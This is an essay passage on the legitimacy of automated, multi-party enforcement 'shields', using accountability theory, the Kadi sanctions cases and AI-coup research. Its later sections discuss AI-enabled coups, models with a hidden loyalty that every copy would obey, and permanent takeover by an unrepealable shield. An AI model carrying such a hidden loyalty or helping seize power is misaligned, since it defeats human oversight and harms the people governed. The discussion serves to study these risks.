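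The argument so far concerns whether the supplier should obey the shield. The laboratory has a different complaint, because nobody told it to do anything. Raz remarked that someone who locks up people with a dangerous disease to protect the public may be justified, but is not exercising authority over them. Cutting off the laboratory is similar, so it needs a justification other than authority, such as the defence of others, which is hard to claim against a laboratory that threatened nobody.

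Democratic accounts of legitimacy require those who hold power to answer to the people they govern. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) describes two models of accountability. In the participation model, the people affected by decisions should hold the powerful to account, while in the delegation model, those who entrusted them with power should do so. In a democracy, both groups are usually the same voters, but a shield can affect people who had no part in authorizing it. If one country's parliament sets up a shield that cuts off a laboratory abroad, that country's voters can remove the government, but the laboratory's staff cannot.

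Giving everyone affected a say is not a workable remedy. As Grant and Keohane point out, anybody who buys petrol would then be entitled to join OPEC's deliberations. They think a world democracy is premature because there is no worldwide public with shared institutions and a habit of discussing common problems. A democratic account of legitimacy therefore provides fairly clear terms for a national shield, whose rules a parliament can adopt and repeal, but offers much less to people outside the country.

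In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell whether those with power over them are using it legitimately. Anyone who exercises power through opaque computer systems must therefore be able to explain those systems to the community as well as to the person affected. By this standard, it would not be enough for the five organisations to explain the lost batch privately to the laboratory. They could fairly object that weapon-makers would also read a public explanation. A shield's operators could publish its standing rule, its error rates and the results of outside tests, while keeping secret which purchases trigger a detector. That might be enough, provided the error rates do not come only from the operators.

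Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which operate where no world democracy exists. Applied to a shield, it would have these parts:

- Democratic states consent to the shield and continue to consent.
- The shield does not persist in violating basic human rights.
- No feasible alternative would provide significantly greater benefits.
- The operators' conduct does not depart badly from the shield's declared procedures and goals.
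- Outsiders can get enough information to judge all this, and can challenge both the shield's goals and the terms on which its operators answer for them.

An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more it meets the conditions about rights, benefits and conduct, though these are not strictly necessary. Buchanan and Keohane's example of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. A shield would fail in a similar way if its operators promised to count shared sources only once but never looked for them.

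Outsiders often cannot measure an institution's benefits or violations, but they can see whether it answers questions. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car. A buyer can reasonably assume the worst. The same reasoning counts against any shield whose operators refuse to publish a list of its targets, as Italy's regulator refused to do for Piracy Shield.

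But the standard may be too lenient for a shield. Buchanan and Keohane note that global institutions generally do not wield coercive power, and so ask less of these institutions than philosophers usually ask of states. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, also argues that undemocratic international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do. That could well be enough to justify a common screening rule for DNA orders, but it is a much weaker basis for disabling somebody's equipment.

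None of these accounts requires a human to consider each action. A speed camera, for example, could satisfy all of them. So anyone who thinks the lack of a decider makes a shield illegitimate needs a further argument.

### Nobody to ask

The argument most often takes roughly this form:

1. Coercing people is legitimate only if they can demand a justification from somebody able to change the decision.
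2. A shield with no decider offers no such person.
3. Therefore its coercion is illegitimate.

The first premise is appealing because explaining a decision to someone and listening to their reply treats them as able to understand reasons and give them. A shield that only cuts people off treats them as faults to be contained.

Taken literally, though, the premise rules out too much. A police officer may shoot a gunman who is about to kill somebody, even though the gunman can demand nothing afterwards and nobody can undo the shooting. A more plausible premise would require different things of different actions. If an action can be undone, its target must be able to reach somebody who can undo it, soon enough for that to help. Before an action that cannot be undone, the target must get a chance to object, unless the threat is too immediate to wait. Even then, somebody must be able to hear the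 complaint afterwards and change the rule.

The DNA supplier might reply that it coerced nobody, since declining an order only withholds help. This is a good reply when suppliers judge separately, because a laboratory refused by one can go to another. But if every supplier acts on the same published probability, a laboratory refused by one will be refused by the rest and will have to stop work. The standing rule makes these ordinary refusals together very like a ban, so the premise should apply.

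The second premise confuses deciding on an action beforehand with being able to change it. The first premise requires only that somebody can change the action, and that can usually be done afterwards. A shield with no decider could still have a complaints office or answer to a court. The original laboratory case had no complaints office, so the second premise was probably true there, but the missing office was a fault in the five organisations' arrangement, not a consequence of automation.

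A defender of the argument could reply that such an office becomes a decider whenever it reviews a cut-off. But the defender would then concede most of what the shield's designers want, since the shield still acts first and a human reviews only the cases that draw complaints.

The argument is much stronger against irreversible actions. If a shield destroys a laboratory's equipment within a second of the probability passing 80%, the owner can obtain only compensation and perhaps a better rule for future cases. An interceptor that hits an incoming missile meets the revised first premise because there was no time to ask, but a shield that destroys the equipment of a laboratory that might finish a weapon next month does not, because there was time.

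### Accountability without a centre

Perhaps the victim doesn't need any one person to ask, if enough different bodies can make trouble for the operators. The legal scholar Julia Black, in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008), studied arrangements in which many public and private bodies regulate the same activity and none is in charge. One of her examples is the Equator Principles, social and environmental standards that banks impose on borrowers who build dams, pipelines and similar projects. When she wrote, no organisation was responsible for issuing, interpreting or revising the principles. A borrower could argue with its own bank, but there was nobody to ask what the principles meant. (The banks set up an association to manage them in 2010.)

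Black describes three ways to hold such a group to account. One regulator can answer for all of them, each can answer for the whole group, or each can answer only for its own part. In the original laboratory case, each organisation answered only for its own part. A complaints office is an attempt to have one body answer for all.

She also gives an example of dispersed power restraining a regulator. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce them. Neither institution would accept its blacklists of countries that did not comply, so it had to stop publishing them in return for their help. A large cloud host could likewise refuse to join a shield until those the shield targets had a right to a hearing.

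But the task force gave way to two institutions that it needed. Black suggests that regulators are less likely to satisfy groups that they don't depend on and that can do little to pressure them. A small laboratory fits that description fairly well. Demands can also conflict. ICANN, which manages internet domain names, repeatedly changed its membership and procedures to please different critics, and on one account that Black cites, it ended up with little legitimacy with anyone. A shield's operators would face security agencies that want secrecy and laboratories that want disclosure. However, Black explains when people accept a regulator, not when they ought to, so her work does not refute the first premise.

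Grant and Keohane list seven accountability mechanisms that already operate in world politics without a world government. Each has a counterpart in the laboratory case.

| Mechanism | Who imposes the cost | Example in the laboratory case |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A superior in the same organisation | A detection company disciplines its engineer |
| Supervisory | An organisation that oversees another | An inspectorate suspends the combining service's licence |
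| Fiscal | Those who provide the money | Members of a consortium withhold their fees |
| Legal | Courts | A judge orders the supplier to resume deliveries |
| Market | Customers and investors | Laboratories take their business elsewhere |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Other detection companies stop sharing data |
| Public reputation | Peers and the wider public | A newspaper reports the lost batch |

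Any of these might make the operators more careful, but most leave the laboratory depending on someone else's decision to act. The exceptions are a court with jurisdiction, which has to consider the laboratory's claim, and an inspectorate, if a statute gave it the same duty. The market mechanism fails when every supplier follows the same figure.

Legitimacy also depends on whom the operators have to satisfy. Grant and Keohane think the World Bank is highly accountable, but mainly to powerful states and much less to the poor people its loans affect. A shield could have the same defect. If its funders fear missed attacks more than lost vaccine, strict accountability to them would lead it to cut off more harmless laboratories. The listed mechanisms can restrain a shield with no centre, but its victims still need at least one body that is required to hear their complaints.

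### The Kadi cases

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden. All UN members had to freeze his assets, and within days the EU added his name to its own list. Humans made the decision, since governments proposed names and the committee agreed to them, but Kadi had difficulty reaching those people. At that time a listed person had to persuade a government to take up the case.

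Kadi sued in the EU's courts, and the lower court ruled against him in 2005. According to a later summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the lower court reasoned that the EU had no latitude in carrying out the UN resolution, so judges could review the freeze only against the most basic rules of international law. The lower court also thought it could not check the Security Council's evidence. The EU was only following the committee, which was not accountable to Kadi.

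The higher court rejected this in 2008. According to the Court of Justice of the European Communities' *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation Freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat's Funds* (2008), the EU's courts had to review the EU's measure in full, even when it carried out a UN resolution. The judges did not require a hearing beforehand, since a freeze works only if it comes as a surprise. But the EU had to give Kadi its grounds when it froze his funds or as soon as possible afterwards, and in seven years it had never told him the evidence. The court annulled the freeze but left it in force for up to three months so that the EU could fix the procedure. It accepted that the freeze might turn out to be justified.

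The committee then supplied a summary of its reasons, and the European Commission listed Kadi again that November. He won in the lower court in 2010, and in July 2013 the higher court dismissed the appeals. It examined each reason and found no evidence for any of them, according to European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013). The Commission could not have supplied any, because it had only the UN's summary. By then the UN had lifted its own restrictions on Kadi, according to FDD's *Europe's Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman* (2013).

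A supplier that cuts off a customer because the published figure is 84% is in a similar position to the Commission. If courts treated it the same way, the supplier could not defend itself by saying it had applied the figure. It would have to obtain the evidence behind the figure or resume deliveries. The 2008 ruling also supports the revised first premise, because it allows a freeze without warning but requires an explanation soon afterwards. The freeze had exceptions for basic expenses such as rent and medical care. Similarly, a shield could let a suspect laboratory keep its freezers running and preserve the batches it has already made.

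The UN changed its procedure while the litigation continued:

- From March 2007 people on the list could send requests for removal to a "focal point" at the UN without going through a government.
- A resolution of June 2008 required the committee to publish a summary of its reasons for each listing.
- In December 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to gather information, talk to the person concerned and report to the committee, which still made the decision.
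- In June 2011 the Council gave the ombudsperson's recommendations more force. A recommendation to remove a name now takes effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the Security Council.

The last change shows how much the rule for handling disagreement can affect the outcome. The committee has 15 members and had required consensus to remove a name. If each member independently had a 10% chance of objecting, a request would have succeeded only about 21% of the time (0.9 to the 15th power). Under the new rule, one member's objection is no longer enough to keep somebody on the list. Kimberly Prost, the first ombudsperson, reviewed Kadi's case, and the committee removed him in October 2012, 11 years after listing him.

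The timing suggests that pressure from the courts contributed to these reforms, although Kadi's was not the only challenge. The reforms were also limited, since the ombudsperson deals only with the list for Al-Qaeda and, later, Islamic State. People on the UN's other sanctions lists have had to use the focal point, which the Council strengthened in 2024.

Court review can weaken the protection. *European Commission Et Al. V. Kadi (E.C.J.)* (2017) describes the 2013 ruling as opening a major gap in the framework for sanctions and suggests that the framework may be in decline as a result. Governments often base listings on intelligence they do not want to show a foreign court, and detection companies would also be reluctant to reveal how they recognise a weapon-maker. A weapon-maker that won its case in one country could also order its DNA there. Judges can examine secret evidence in private,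 which reduces the secrecy problem but makes it harder for the target to respond to the evidence.

Kadi's case therefore weakens part of the argument about having nobody to ask. The UN had deciders from the beginning, but for years he could not get an answer from them. A laboratory cut off by an automatic shield would be better off than he was if it could reach a complaints office the same morning.

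### The power to refuse

Dispersal may also make a shield more legitimate, because abusing it would take the cooperation of more people. In August 1991 hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but members of the KGB's Alpha Group refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought emphasise this kind of check in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. If AI systems can do their work, a small group may be able to take power without persuading anyone else.

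A shield made of many services may restore the check, depending on who controls the services and how many of them must cooperate to carry out an order. Suppose somebody gives an abusive order, such as one to cut off an opposition party's communications, and each independent person or principal has a 20% chance of refusing.

| Arrangement | Chance that the order succeeds |
|---|---|
| Ten independent people, all needed | 11% |
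| Ten independent people, any five enough | 99% |
| Ten services under three independent principals, all needed | 51% |
| Ten services under one principal | 80% |

Adding services under one principal adds no protection. Dividing control among ten people also adds little if an order can be carried out without half of them, so there must also be a rule that lets each principal stop at least its own part. But the same rule lets a single principal protect a weapon-maker, whether through error or corruption.

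There may be even fewer independent refusals if services with different owners rely on the same developer's model. Tomašev and colleagues observe that agents in a large network may be copies of one base model. They count this as an advantage because it makes the agents less likely to conflict, but it is a disadvantage for preventing abuse. If the developer has given the model a hidden loyalty, a danger the Forethought report identifies, services with ten different owners could all comply with the same order. The report recommends training models to refuse, which would help, but the same pretext would probably fool all copies of a model.

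To refuse an order, people also need to know what it is for. The soldiers in Moscow knew which building they were to storm. In a shield, a ministry could add "foreign interference" to the list of threats, a detector could flag the opposition's donors, a second service could combine the scores, and a bank could close the accounts. Each principal would see only its own narrow task. Dividing the work among services can therefore weaken the check even if every service has a conscientious principal. A useful safeguard would be to show each principal who the target is, what the combined action will do and why, at least when there is time. That conflicts with the Foresight Institute's wish to keep data encrypted until a threat appears, though the system could reveal the target at that point.

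Principals must also differ in their interests. Grant and Keohane warn that cooperation within informal networks of regulators and antiterrorist agencies from different countries can easily turn into collusion against outsiders. If five separate detection companies depend on the same ministry for contracts, none of them is in a good position to refuse it.

### The fear of a permanent takeover

A shield might also become a new ruler even if nobody misuses it. The Foresight Institute admits this fear in its chapter and thinks a takeover could happen gradually, as an existing power extends its surveillance and automated forces. The Institute's main defense of trying to build a multipolar shield is that automated enforcement is probably coming anyway, and if nobody tries to build a version with internal controls, society will get one without them.

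That is a reason to try, but it does not show that the result would be legitimate. The same chapter gives the discouraging example of ThinThread, a prototype developed by William Binney, an official at the US National Security Agency. It would have kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it and eventually adopted a system without those protections. As the institute acknowledges, a power able to deploy a constrained shield could also deploy an equally powerful one without the constraints. Such a power might promise the constraints and then leave them out.

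If a permanent shield is designed so that no group can seize it, it may also be impossible to repeal. Suppose 20 principals run it and all must agree to change a standing rule. Even if each is 90% likely to support a particular reform, and they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is only about 12%. The rule could outlast the threat it was meant for, even though nearly everybody wanted to change it. Such a shield would violate Buchanan and Keohane's requirement that outsiders be able to contest and revise its goals, and there would be no single ruler to remove in order to change it.

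One remedy is to reverse the default, as the Security Council did for the ombudsperson's recommendations. Each standing rule could lapse after two years unless 14 of the 20 principals renewed it, so seven could end a rule by withholding their support. Attackers would know the renewal date, so the principals would have to vote well before it. They would also need a way to check that the machines had stopped, which is difficult when each principal can inspect only its own.

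A vote among principals does not help people who have no vote. The Foresight Institute wants "all parties" to deploy the shield simultaneously, but the states able to deploy one are likely to be few and rich. A small country that never joined may see an agreement between the great powers to police its laboratories as the takeover that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Its government would have more reason to accept the shield if it could inspect the evidence against its laboratories and challenge a wrongful cut-off in a court that those powers had agreed to obey.
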